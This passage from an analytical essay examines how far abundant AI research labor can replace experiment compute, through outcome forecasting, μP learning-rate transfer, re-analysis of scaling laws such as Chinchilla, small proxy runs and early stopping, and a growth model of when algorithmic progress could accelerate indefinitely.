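To weigh gains against compute, a laboratory also needs to know how large each gain will be. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to solutions for eight machine-learning competitions, then tested the changes. They asked for improvements in half the cases and for plausible changes that would worsen the score in the other half. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of five forecasters, correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen for 82 percent of the changes. Its forecasts accounted for 49 percent of the variation in results, compared with 38 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 13 percent for Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

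All five models underestimated large changes. For Opus 5.5, an actual change of 1 corresponded to a forecast of about 0.6. Any forecaster who is unsure will make predictions that stay closer to the average than the results do. This is no reason to raise the forecasts for ambitious ideas, because a laboratory has to estimate the result from the forecast, and the same figures imply that an idea with a forecast gain of 1 delivered about 0.8.

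Abundant labor makes such a forecaster more useful because it supplies more ideas to choose from. Bansal and colleagues show that if forecasts and results follow a bell curve, the idea with the highest forecast brings a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain over a typical one, where R² is the share of variation in results that the forecasts account for. For Opus 5.5, that fraction is 70 percent. The best of 1,000 ideas is on average 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical one, so Opus 5.5's top pick would be about 2.3 standard deviations better. A team testing ideas at random would need about 50 tests to find one that good, and about 5 to match Kimi K3's top pick.

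Adding more ideas to the list has diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 ideas to a million raises the top choice only from 2.3 to 3.4 standard deviations above average. The calculation assumes that the bell curve holds for the most extreme forecasts, where a few hundred results provide little evidence, and that the ideas are different from one another.

Measured savings are smaller. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a predictor to a research agent that had 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 tasks. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament to choose which one to run. With the predictor, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score it otherwise reached in 24, making it about 1.6 times as fast. Its average score after 24 hours was 0.711 with the predictor and 0.684 without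 it.

Picking the best candidate every time wouldn't have raised that score much further. Foster and colleagues also ran all 15 candidates at each step and kept the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra runs against the agent, and it reached 0.748. The predictor captured about 40 percent of the possible gain, or 70 percent in a version that could run small pilot experiments first. The small possible gain suggests that the candidates were often alike, or that the choice at each step matters less than having more steps. Writing 15 programs for each one that runs also takes inference compute, which a laboratory with a single pool of chips would have to subtract from the compute it saves.

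*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a broader skill that includes forecasting. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming, so differences in coding ability don't affect the score. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert on each task with 2.3 times less compute (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is direct evidence that better thinking can replace experiment compute, and it doesn't rely on wages or spending data. But the tasks are small and have a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, this compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for an earlier model, Opus 5.0. The human experts had been given the scoring method, and with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

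The same study tested how well models could forecast 1,173 experiment scores, given a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same attempt. Using the last score as the forecast gave an average error of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Rerunning some experiments with new random starting points showed that no forecaster could get below about 0.21. The best models had closed half of the gap between those two errors. If the trend since GPT-4 Turbo continued, models would close 90 percent of it by about 2030.

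### Thinking longer or having more records

Extra labor appears to help more when it goes into studying past results than into thinking longer about each idea. When Wang and colleagues raised the language model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, the rank correlation for the 100-million-parameter model rose from 0.61 to 0.65. When they left the effort low and added records of earlier experiments, it rose to 0.89. Across 13 language models, the weakest with records did better than the strongest without them.

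Other results mostly point the same way. Wen and colleagues got their 77 percent by training GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of past comparisons. Training it on its own written reasoning about them gave 48 percent, no better than the untrained model. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of how well AI agents choose small experiments, a team of agents did not on average propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model. Bansal and colleagues found a clearer benefit from more reasoning. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 49 percent of the variation at the highest reasoning level, up from 35 percent at the lowest. Their forecasters had no earlier results to study, so reasoning was the main thing they could do more of.

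Jaffe and Sherburn forced Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began to write down numerical forecasts and set conditions for stopping a run early. Its compute multiplier rose 1.38-fold at a 53 percent higher cost, but the interval for that change runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the multiplier may not have improved.

Forecasting depends on records of past experiments, which limits how far labor can replace compute this way. Wang and colleagues' records took 171,862 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $340,000 at $2 an hour. Anyone who forecasts from them is partly relying on that earlier compute. A laboratory can use the same records for any number of forecasts, so forecasting still saves compute. But if the laboratory cut back sharply on new experiments, its records would fall behind its models, and its forecasts would probably get worse.

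### Ideas with few past tests

Forecasts may be least accurate for large experiments, which labs have few records of. Wang and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because their settings differ widely in how much compute they use. The table shows the average chip-hours per experiment in each setting.

| Setting | H100-hours per experiment | Earlier results supplied | Rank correlation without them | With them |
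|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model faster | 16 | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Training a 100-million-parameter model | 18 | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Teaching a small model math from a larger one | 37 | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 72 | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 407 | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Forecasts were worst in the setting with the most expensive experiments. Its subject doesn't seem unusually hard to predict, since forecasts made without earlier results were about as good there as in two cheaper settings. But adding earlier results raised the correlation by only 0.14 there, compared with 0.27 or more in every other setting. This fits the view that a shortage of past tests makes forecasts worse, though there are only five settings, and they differ in much besides cost. Wang and colleagues also caused part of the shortage by supplying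 only 34 of the 149 coding results and keeping the rest for testing.

Forecasts also get worse outside the field a model was trained on. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small language model on more than 10,000 pairs of ideas about language processing. It picked the winner in 77 percent of new pairs from that field but only 46 percent from others, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. They used the same strict scoring as Wen and colleagues, so 46 percent is still better than guessing. The pairs from other fields were probably also harder, because Mule and colleagues did not filter out close contests and because GPT-5, which had no special training, fell from 61 to 46 percent. Unfamiliarity therefore probably explains about half of the small model's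 drop.

Some evidence points the other way. Wen and colleagues checked whether their system did worse on particular kinds of idea. It was right 81 percent of the time when the idea more focused on new architectures won, and 74 percent when that idea lost. If anything, the system slightly favored new architectures over practical refinements. But someone had the resources to test all of these ideas and thought them worth publishing. None of the studies covers near-frontier experiments, and the runs in Bansal and colleagues' study lasted 15 minutes at most.

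Screening reduces the compute needed per success by a larger factor when success is rarer, so forecasts can be somewhat worse for large tests than for small ones without strengthening the preference for small tests. Suppose 20 percent of tweaks and 5 percent of architectures succeed. The predictor from the screening example reduces the compute needed per success by a factor of 2.5 for tweaks and 3.5 for architectures, which weakens the preference for tweaks. If the predictor lets through 30 percent of bad architectures instead of 20 percent, the two factors are about equal. At 40 percent, the factor for architectures is only 1.9, and the preference for tweaks grows. In the earlier case with labor nearly free, the architecture needed a factor 1.25 times that of the tweak, so the predictor could let through at most about 23 percent of bad architectures.

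The number of ideas also matters. If automated researchers can write 1,000 tweaks but only ten architectures, a predictor as good as Opus 5.5 would find a tweak 2.3 standard deviations better than the average tweak, but an architecture only 1.1 better than the average architecture. The architecture could still be the better choice, since architectures probably vary much more in value, but abundant labor adds more to the list of tweaks.

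Results from small experiments might improve forecasts for large ones. In Wang and colleagues' study, results from four training setups raised the average rank correlation of predictions for a fifth from 0.63 to 0.73. This is evidence that knowledge carries over between training setups, but all five used models of 100 to 190 million parameters, so the result doesn't show whether it carries over to much larger models.

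A laboratory can also run large tests partly to learn how to forecast them. Agrawal and colleagues extend their model to this case, in which a researcher tests a less promising candidate to improve later predictions in a part of the search space with little data. Such a test looks like a poor use of compute if only its own expected gain is counted. It also uses a lot of compute. At the average compute use in that setting, the 34 coding results took about 13,800 chip-hours, enough for roughly 775 experiments on the 100-million-parameter model. A laboratory that follows its forecasts closely will therefore tend to collect more of the kinds of results it already has plenty of, and its forecasts for large tests will improve slowly, if at all.

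## Replacing new runs with theory and analysis of existing runs

A team that forecasts well can skip its least promising experiments, but it still has to run the others. Researchers can sometimes answer a question with almost no new runs. They may have a theory of how results change with model size, which lets them use a small run to answer a question about a large one. Or they may find the answer in runs that someone else has already done.

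### Carrying training settings from a small model to a large one

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes a model's weights. Training breaks down if the rate is too high and wastes compute if it is too low, and the best value depends on the model's size. In one *Tensor Programs V* (2022) test, the best learning rate for a simple network changed about tenfold as its width, the number of units in each layer, grew from 256 to 8,192. Using the narrowest network's best rate on the widest network gave very bad results. Tuning the learning rate directly on a large model avoids this problem but requires training the model several times.

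The reason is that each unit in a hidden layer multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the results. Training moves each weight in a direction that depends on its input, so the changes tend to add up instead of canceling. If one training step shifts each term of the sum by 0.001, the sum shifts by about 0.26 at a width of 256. At a width of 4,096, it shifts by about 4.1, which may be enough to disrupt training. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the shift back to about 0.26.

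The embedding layer looks up a stored list of numbers for each word and doesn't sum across the width, so its learning rate doesn't need to be reduced. A single learning rate low enough for the hidden layers of a very wide model would leave the embedding layer almost untrained.

An earlier paper in the same series had worked out rules for setting each layer's learning rate and starting weights according to width, known as maximal update parameterization or μP. *Tensor Programs V* extended the rules to Adam, a widely used method for updating weights. For hidden layers, the rule is

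learning rate at width n = base rate × (base width / n)

A team can then find the best base rate on a narrow model and use it for a wide one without further tuning. The 2022 paper did this for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, using a small model with 40 million. All the tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the final run, while testing one alternative setting on the full model would have taken as much as the final run itself. The researchers also tried 256 combinations of settings on a small version of BERT, an early language model, which took about as much compute as training the largest BERT once.

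The tuned GPT-3 model did better than the original and about as well as one twice its size, but better settings may explain only part of the gain because the tuned model also used a different attention mechanism and higher numerical precision. A translation experiment gives a cleaner comparison. The same compute covered either five combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide, and the 64 small trials led to a slightly better median result. Copying settings from the small model to the full one without the theory made training fail.

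*Tensor Programs V* is a clear case of labor replacing compute, and it took a lot of labor. It was the fifth paper in its series and the first with a major practical use. Cheap cognitive labor would make such long theoretical projects easier to justify, since a laboratory can develop the theory once and use it for every later model.

### The runs that a theory still needs

The derivation covers width, but for depth, batch size and training length, *Tensor Programs V* relied on experiments, and the best spread of starting weights did not carry over well between models of different depths. The lack of a derivation for training length is especially awkward because long runs are the hardest for a laboratory to repeat. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) offers an empirical rule that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the cube root of training length, so a run eight times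 as long needs half the rate. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) starts from a hypothesis about noise in training and checks the resulting rule with more runs.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, used μP to choose the learning rate for a 155-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. They first tried nine learning rates at each of four widths to check that the theory worked for their architecture. Then they trained five small models, fitted a line to how the best rate changed with training length, and extended the line to 10 trillion tokens. The five runs took about 1 percent of the final run's compute. Without the theory, they would have repeated the search at two larger widths, which would have taken about another 4 percent.

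The final run was stable and the model did well on benchmarks. This gives the theory only limited support, because nobody trained the same model at another learning rate. A somewhat higher or lower rate might have worked better, and testing that would have taken many times the compute the theory was supposed to save.

Later work has found that μP often works for reasons other than those in the theory. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how strongly weight changes add up across a layer while language models train. The theory's assumption held only briefly at the start. After that, weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, was the main reason wide and narrow models kept behaving alike. μP mainly helped by giving wide models a gentler start, and a slower initial rise in the learning rate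 could largely replace μP.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, identified four differences between μP and the standard rules and tested all 16 combinations. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate alone gave nearly all of the benefit. They also note that the theory assumes few training steps relative to the model's width and a fixed amount of data, while real runs have many steps and use more data for larger models. Researchers needed compute for many training runs to learn which parts of this labor-saving theory mattered.

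Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* They trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. At both sizes, a learning rate from a formula fitted to smaller runs gave consistently better benchmark results than one transferred with μP. They also found that using separate learning rates for different layers did not noticeably help, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result.

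Fitting the formula took a lot of compute, however. Zhou and colleagues trained models of four sizes on about 120 billion tokens each and searched over seven learning rates. Judging by parameters times tokens, a full set of 28 runs would take roughly as much compute as the 12-billion-parameter run. A laboratory can reuse such a formula, but only while its architecture and data stay similar. The choice between theory and fitting therefore depends partly on the price of compute, and a laboratory with abundant labor and scarce compute might accept a slightly worse learning rate from theory.

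Mathematical proof lags well behind practice. The first formal proof that the best learning rate carries over between widths came in 2026 and covers only linear networks, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). Such a proof isn't enough to show that a small model is useful, because its best learning rate must already be close to the large model's while its performance is still much worse. Otherwise, there would be no point in training the large model. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) studies when this happens in very simple networks as width and training length grow together. For the models that laboratories actually train, researchers still need runs to confirm that the learning rate carries over.

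### Learning from models that already exist

To find out whether asking a model to reason step by step helps large models more than small ones, a team would usually train a family of models of many sizes and fit a scaling relation, a formula for how performance changes with compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses models that other organizations had already released.

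Different model families need different amounts of compute to reach the same ability, so training compute alone is a poor basis for comparing them. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Three weighted combinations of these scores, S₁, S₂ and S₃, accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. Within a family, the first of them rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The researchers then predicted performance on harder tasks with an S-shaped curve:

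accuracy ≈ 1/(1 + e^−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃))

The curve, fitted to the 47 models that had used the least training compute, predicted the results of the other 30 much better than training compute alone could. Predictions published in advance for future models also held up on 20 later models. The method also predicted how much stronger models would benefit from step-by-step reasoning, and 12 well-chosen models were enough to show the trend. This took no training compute, although running the models on tests takes some inference compute.

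The method works for questions about existing models. Ruan and colleagues call the high cost of scaling experiments unavoidable when choosing settings for training a new model. A team with a new architecture has the same problem, since no released model uses that architecture.

Existing models can answer some questions about training if someone has already varied the relevant factor. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) estimates from 52 public models how different kinds of training text help or hinder each other. Its most informative data came from a project that deliberately trained models with code, math or other kinds of text left out. Without such runs, an analyst has to compare models that differ in many ways at once. If the companies that use a lot of code also have the best engineers, code will look more useful than it is. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model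 Research* (2026) explains that observational data alone cannot show whether such a comparison is fair, and that an analyst needs an experiment or prior knowledge of how the data came about.

Choices in the analysis can also change the answer. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examines published results for models trained on two collections of web text. On one task, the collections looked equally good when the analysis measured prediction error on ordinary web text, but one looked much better when it measured prediction error on computer code.

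### Finding errors in a published fit

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models to find the best balance between model size and the amount of training data. Their findings, named after their model Chinchilla, influenced how other companies trained theirs. One of their three methods fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and the fit determines A, B, α and β as well.

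Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked this fit without training any models. They didn't have the data, so they extracted it from a scatter plot in the original paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute, and the dot's color gave the model's error to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 points, left out five outliers and fitted the formula again.

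The published values implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new fit implied about 20, which was the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla and roughly what their other two methods gave. The published margins of error were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them. Rounding in the published values made the fit even worse.

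According to the corrected formula, a laboratory with Chinchilla's compute that relied on the erroneous one and used 70 tokens per parameter would have needed about 17 percent more compute to reach the same prediction error as with the right ratio. Probably few laboratories did this, because the other two methods had already given the right ratio.

The mistake may have done more harm in research that built on the formula. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues extended it to cover training repeatedly on the same text. Their version favored smaller models and more repetition. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that fitting the base formula to Muennighoff and colleagues' own data instead reverses that advice, favoring larger models.

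Re-analysis could not determine the best ratio of training tokens to parameters at larger scales. For models trained with 10²⁶ or more calculations, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the data were compatible with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. A better estimate would save a meaningful share of the compute for runs of that size, but would require new runs at scales the original data don't cover.

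### How well AI systems analyze old runs

*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can find scaling relations by themselves. In 30 tasks, eight systems received the results of past training runs and had to write a formula to predict the results of larger runs. Each attempt was limited to an hour and two ordinary processors. The typical formula explained 72 to 75 percent of the variation in the larger runs, compared with 46 percent for a standard scaling formula. This gap overstates the systems' advantage, because Meng and colleagues had picked tasks on which the standard formula did poorly.

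The eight systems differed by only three percentage points, even though they included both leading models and smaller, cheaper ones. This suggests that the data limited the results more than the quality of the thinking did, and that extra labor would add little once a competent system has all the runs.

The choice of runs made a much larger difference. In a second version, the systems had to buy each result at a notional price, usually the compute that the run had used. Meng and colleagues set no spending limit but told the systems that total spending would be reported alongside accuracy. The typical share of variation explained fell to between 24 and 57 percent, though systems that bought every run did about as well as before. In one failed attempt, the system never looked at two combinations of batch size and learning rate that appeared in the test, and its predictions were far worse than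 guessing the average. Meng and colleagues also applied a fixed formula to different selections of runs. Runs spread over a range of prices gave better predictions than the lowest-priced runs from every group of models. Many small runs may therefore be of little help in predicting a large one, however well someone analyzes them.

AI systems can also look for errors like the one in the Chinchilla fit. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. If papers on AI training have a similar rate of problems, automated checking could prevent many experiments based on false results. But someone also has to check the concerns, and adding more AI reviewers may not help much. The review cites a panel of nine AI judges whose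 errors were so similar that the panel was only about as useful as two independent judges.

Missing records would limit automated analysts too. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling relations, found that many of the papers omit details needed to repeat the analysis.

### When the useful records run out

Researchers keep returning to the data from the Chinchilla plot to study new questions. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) uses all 245 points to show that flexible statistical methods predict held-out points better than the standard formula does. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) tests a theory of scaling on 235 Chinchilla points. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that discrepancies of up to 15 percent in the reported model sizes barely affect the main conclusions. None of these analyses adds a larger model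 or a different architecture to the data.

Laboratories have far more records than they publish, and nobody outside knows how much of them their staff have studied. Suppose a laboratory has records of 10,000 runs, adds 2,000 a year, and employs people who can study 1,000 a year closely. Automated researchers could go through the whole backlog in the first year. After that, they would have only the 2,000 new runs a year to study, however cheap their labor was. They could still use the old runs to answer new questions, but those runs would become less relevant as the laboratory changed its models. The savings from analysis may therefore be large at first and then depend on how much compute the laboratory uses for new experiments.

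### Tuning known methods or testing costly ideas

Most of the compute saved in these cases was saved on work with known methods. μP helped to tune transformers, the Chinchilla re-analysis corrected the advice on how large to make them, and observational scaling relations predicted how existing models would respond to known techniques. The savings were also small compared with a company's total R&D compute. Kim and colleagues avoided tuning runs that would have used about 4 percent as much compute as their final run. If final runs take a tenth of a company's R&D compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, that would be 0.4 percent of the total.

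Developers already make some of these savings. Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models that use versions of μP, and they see signs that Meta, xAI and OpenAI have used similar methods. To save more compute this way, cheaper labor would have to produce new theories or extend old ones to architectures they don't yet cover.

Such extensions could considerably reduce the compute needed to test ideas that require large experiments. In the earlier example, a tweak needs 1 unit of compute and is worth 1, while an architecture needs 25 units and is worth 20. Suppose the 25 units are for five large runs of 5 units each, at different learning rates, because nobody knows which rate suits the architecture. With a theory that covers the new design, the team could tune small copies for 1 unit in total and then do a single large run for 5, so the test would take 6 units instead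 of 25. The tweak would gain little, because its test models are already small and the theory becomes unreliable for very narrow models and very short runs.

When labor is nearly free, the architecture overtakes the tweak if its test shrinks by a factor at least 1.25 times as large as the tweak's. If the tweak's test doesn't shrink at all, the architecture's total has to stay below 20 units, which leaves up to 14 units for checking that the theory works for the new design. Kim and colleagues used short runs of 1.3 billion tokens each for their check, so 14 units might well be enough for a design that resembles existing ones, but an architecture that breaks the theory's assumptions could need far more.

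A team that would have done only one large run saves no compute this way, but it gets a fairer test because it is less likely to reject a good architecture over a badly chosen learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* notes that researchers often tune an idea on small models and then find that the settings work poorly on large ones. But even a perfectly tuned small model doesn't show whether the architecture's advantage will last as the model grows.

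## Running smaller experiments and checking that the results hold at scale

Extra labor could also help teams use less compute on the small runs that test new ideas, or make those runs more reliable. Researchers can choose better measurements, stop weak runs early, or plan a set of runs so that each one helps answer several questions. How much compute this saves depends on how often the idea that does best in small runs also does best in large ones.

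### How often small runs choose the right data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can show which training text is better for a larger one. They trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and compared each pair of collections using ten multiple-choice benchmarks. In about 80 percent of pairs, the collection that scored better at 150 million parameters also scored better at 1 billion, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Training a 150-million-parameter model takes about 2 percent as much compute as training the largest one.

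Some of the wrong choices come from noise. Two models with a billion parameters trained on the same text can differ by a couple of percentage points because of their random starting points. Other wrong choices come from crossovers, where one collection of training text is better for small models and another is better for large ones. Repeating the small runs reduces errors from noise but not from crossovers. Fitting a trend through several model sizes could in principle catch crossovers, but none of the eight methods Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better decisions than using a single size with the same compute.

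A better measurement helped more. Magnusson and colleagues recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, rather than the number of correct answers. This probability shows progress even while the model still gets the question wrong. On several benchmarks, including two programming tests, models with 0.01 percent of the full compute then picked the right collection more than 80 percent of the time. Changing the measurement took thought but no extra training. However, predictions for two math benchmarks stayed close to chance.

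Other researchers have found similar savings in compute. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that when small models were trained at their usual learning rates, the resulting rankings of datasets only roughly matched those from large models, with a rank correlation below 0.75. Lowering the learning rate raised the correlation above 0.92 without increasing the compute for any run. The project took more than 20,000 training runs, but other teams can use the result without repeating them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) looks for better measurements for models of 4 to 90 million parameters, whose benchmark scores are often no better than guessing and whose error on ordinary text poorly predicts later performance.

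These results are encouraging for choosing data, but training the largest models in *DataDecide* took only about 7 × 10²⁰ calculations. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations is about 140,000 times larger. *DataDecide* also used the same architecture throughout, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence of how well small runs work for choosing between architectures.

### Stopping weak runs early

Suppose a team wants to find the best of 16 ways to filter its data, and a full run takes 8 units of compute. Finishing all 16 runs would take 128 units. The team could instead pause every run after 1 unit, continue the best eight to 2 units, the best four to 4 units and the best two to the end. This takes 40 units, less than a third as much.

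The method works only if unfinished runs are informative. Magnusson and colleagues found that partly trained models were as useful for choosing data as smaller, fully trained models that had used the same compute. An unfinished run also has the advantage that the team can continue it if it looks promising.

Automated researchers could compare all runs every few minutes, which would be tedious for people. Even with frequent checks, the main risk is still stopping a method that learns slowly at first but does better in the end. Comparing an unfinished run with a finished one can also be misleading, because teams usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which can change the results considerably.

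Early stopping can save a similar share of compute on large and small runs. It saves the most when a team has many candidates to compare. A team testing a single new architecture can only compare its run with an earlier run of the old design at the same stage.

### Testing several changes in one set of runs

Researchers often test one change at a time against the existing recipe. They can learn more from the same number of runs by testing changes in combination, which statisticians call a factorial design. The table shows invented results for three changes, where a lower prediction error is better.

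| Optimizer | Normalization | Data filter | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 3.00 |
| New | Old | Old | 2.96 |
| Old | New | Old | 2.94 |
| New | New | Old | 2.93 |
| Old | Old | New | 2.98 |
| New | Old | New | 2.94 |
| Old | New | New | 2.92 |
| New | New | New | 2.91 |

The four runs with the new optimizer have an average error of 2.935, and the four without it have an average of 2.960, so the optimizer lowers the error by 0.025 on average. The same calculation gives reductions of 0.045 for the normalization method and 0.020 for the data filter. Each comparison uses all eight runs. To measure each change separately with the same precision, the team would need four runs of the old recipe and four for each change, or 16 in total. With seven changes, a well-chosen set of eight runs could replace 32.

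The saving for seven changes depends on their effects adding up. In the table they don't, since the new optimizer lowers the error by 0.04 with the old normalization but only by 0.01 with the new one. Eight runs can reveal this for three changes, but with seven changes the team could mistake the joint effect of two changes for the effect of a third.

Real improvements overlap in this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much several well-known changes to language models reduce the compute needed to reach a given error. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold reduction, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction. A team that tests changes one at a time would therefore overestimate their combined effect. To detect the overlap, it would need to run enough tests of the changes in combination.

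Combined tests help more with small tweaks than with architectures, because one model can include both a new optimizer and a new data filter but not two rival architectures. A team could still add one tweak to an architecture test, using four runs where separate tests of the same precision would need six. That cuts the number of runs by a third, whereas combining seven tweaks cuts it by three quarters. Combined tests on their own would therefore strengthen the preference for tweaks.

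### The extrapolation factor

Whitfill and Wu give the number of informative experiments as E = x × K/T, where K is a laboratory's experiment compute, T is its training compute, and the extrapolation factor x is how many times smaller than full size a run can be and still be informative. If runs at a thousandth of full size are enough, x is 1,000, and a laboratory with equal K and T can do a thousand experiments instead of one. For choosing data, the 150-million-parameter models in *DataDecide* correspond to an x of about 50, but only if being right 80 percent of the time is good enough.

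One might expect an x of 1,000 to settle whether a shortage of compute can stop AI systems from improving themselves faster and faster. In Whitfill and Wu's model it doesn't. They describe the speed at which algorithms improve as

speed = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the efficiency of today's algorithms, F is research effort, θ is a constant and λ again allows for duplicated work. The exponent φ measures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. An intelligence explosion, in this model, requires A to grow at an ever-increasing percentage rate while the chips stay the same.

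Better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, so labor grows along with A. If labor and experiments are gross substitutes, research effort eventually grows in proportion to labor, and an explosion requires φ + λ > 1. If they are gross complements, research effort cannot exceed a fixed multiple of E. Raising x from 1 to 1,000 raises that limit a thousandfold, but research effort still levels off below it. After that, growth can keep speeding up only if φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible because a human staff of constant size could then have caused an explosion without AI.

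A fixed x can therefore make research much faster without changing whether it accelerates indefinitely. The result changes if more labor raises x. Suppose each one percent increase in labor raises x by η percent, with η between 0 and 1. The number of informative experiments then grows with labor, so there is no longer a ceiling. Substituting this into Whitfill and Wu's equation changes the condition for complements from φ > 1 to

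φ + ηλ > 1

For example, if φ is 0.7 and λ is 0.5, an explosion can't happen when x is fixed. If x rises with labor, an explosion requires η above 0.6, so ten times as much labor has to raise x more than about fourfold.

Growth in x probably can't continue at that rate. Five such steps would raise x from 1,000 to about a million, so a useful test would take a millionth of the compute of a full run. At some point the model is too small to learn the behavior the team wants to study, and extra labor can't shrink the test any further. The ceiling then returns, though much higher than before.

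A single value of x also hides differences between kinds of ideas. If better methods raise x from 100 to 1,000 for tweaks but leave it at 10 for new architectures, the average laboratory experiment uses less compute, but testing new architectures becomes less attractive relative to testing tweaks.

### Improvements that grow with scale

Extrapolating from small experiments is hardest for improvements whose benefit depends on scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that these account for most of the past progress they could reconstruct. They first removed or replaced individual components of a small transformer, such as the optimizer, normalization method or way of encoding word order, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together less than tenfold.

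They then compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a leading design for language models before the transformer. They trained both designs at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters and measured how quickly the error fell as compute grew. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. As compute grew, the error of a modern transformer fell at nearly the same rate as that of a version with several older components, so the newer components saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

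Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² calculations.

| Improvement | Estimated reduction in compute at 2023 scale | Grows with scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other changes combined | 2.6-fold | No |

The total efficiency gain is about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent improvements account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally.

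The 88 percent is a share of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. An earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues put total progress between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. If the whole difference between the two totals came from improvements that work equally well at any scale, the scale-dependent share would fall to about 72 percent. The reconstructed total is also very uncertain, because the largest models in the LSTM comparison were hundreds of times smaller than those of 2023. If the gap between the two designs' rates of improvement were 25 percent smaller or larger, the reconstructed total would be about 500-fold or 36,000-fold, even with the results at 10¹⁶ calculations held fixed. Better tuning of the LSTMs could also change the result. Gundlach and colleagues still attribute most of the reconstructed progress to the same two improvements when they vary these assumptions.

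### How small tests can reject good ideas

Small runs can mislead researchers about how to balance model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute for larger models and relatively little for more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later work traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan and colleagues had studied.

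Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the 2020 advice wastes, taking the 2022 results as correct. By this formula, the two recommendations barely differ at 10¹⁹ calculations, so a team comparing them directly at that scale would have had no reason to switch. At 1.3 × 10²² calculations, a team following the 2020 advice needs 3.7 times as much compute as one following the 2022 advice, and at 10²⁴ about 18 times as much. It is unclear how much compute developers actually wasted, because many did not publish how they chose the size of their models.

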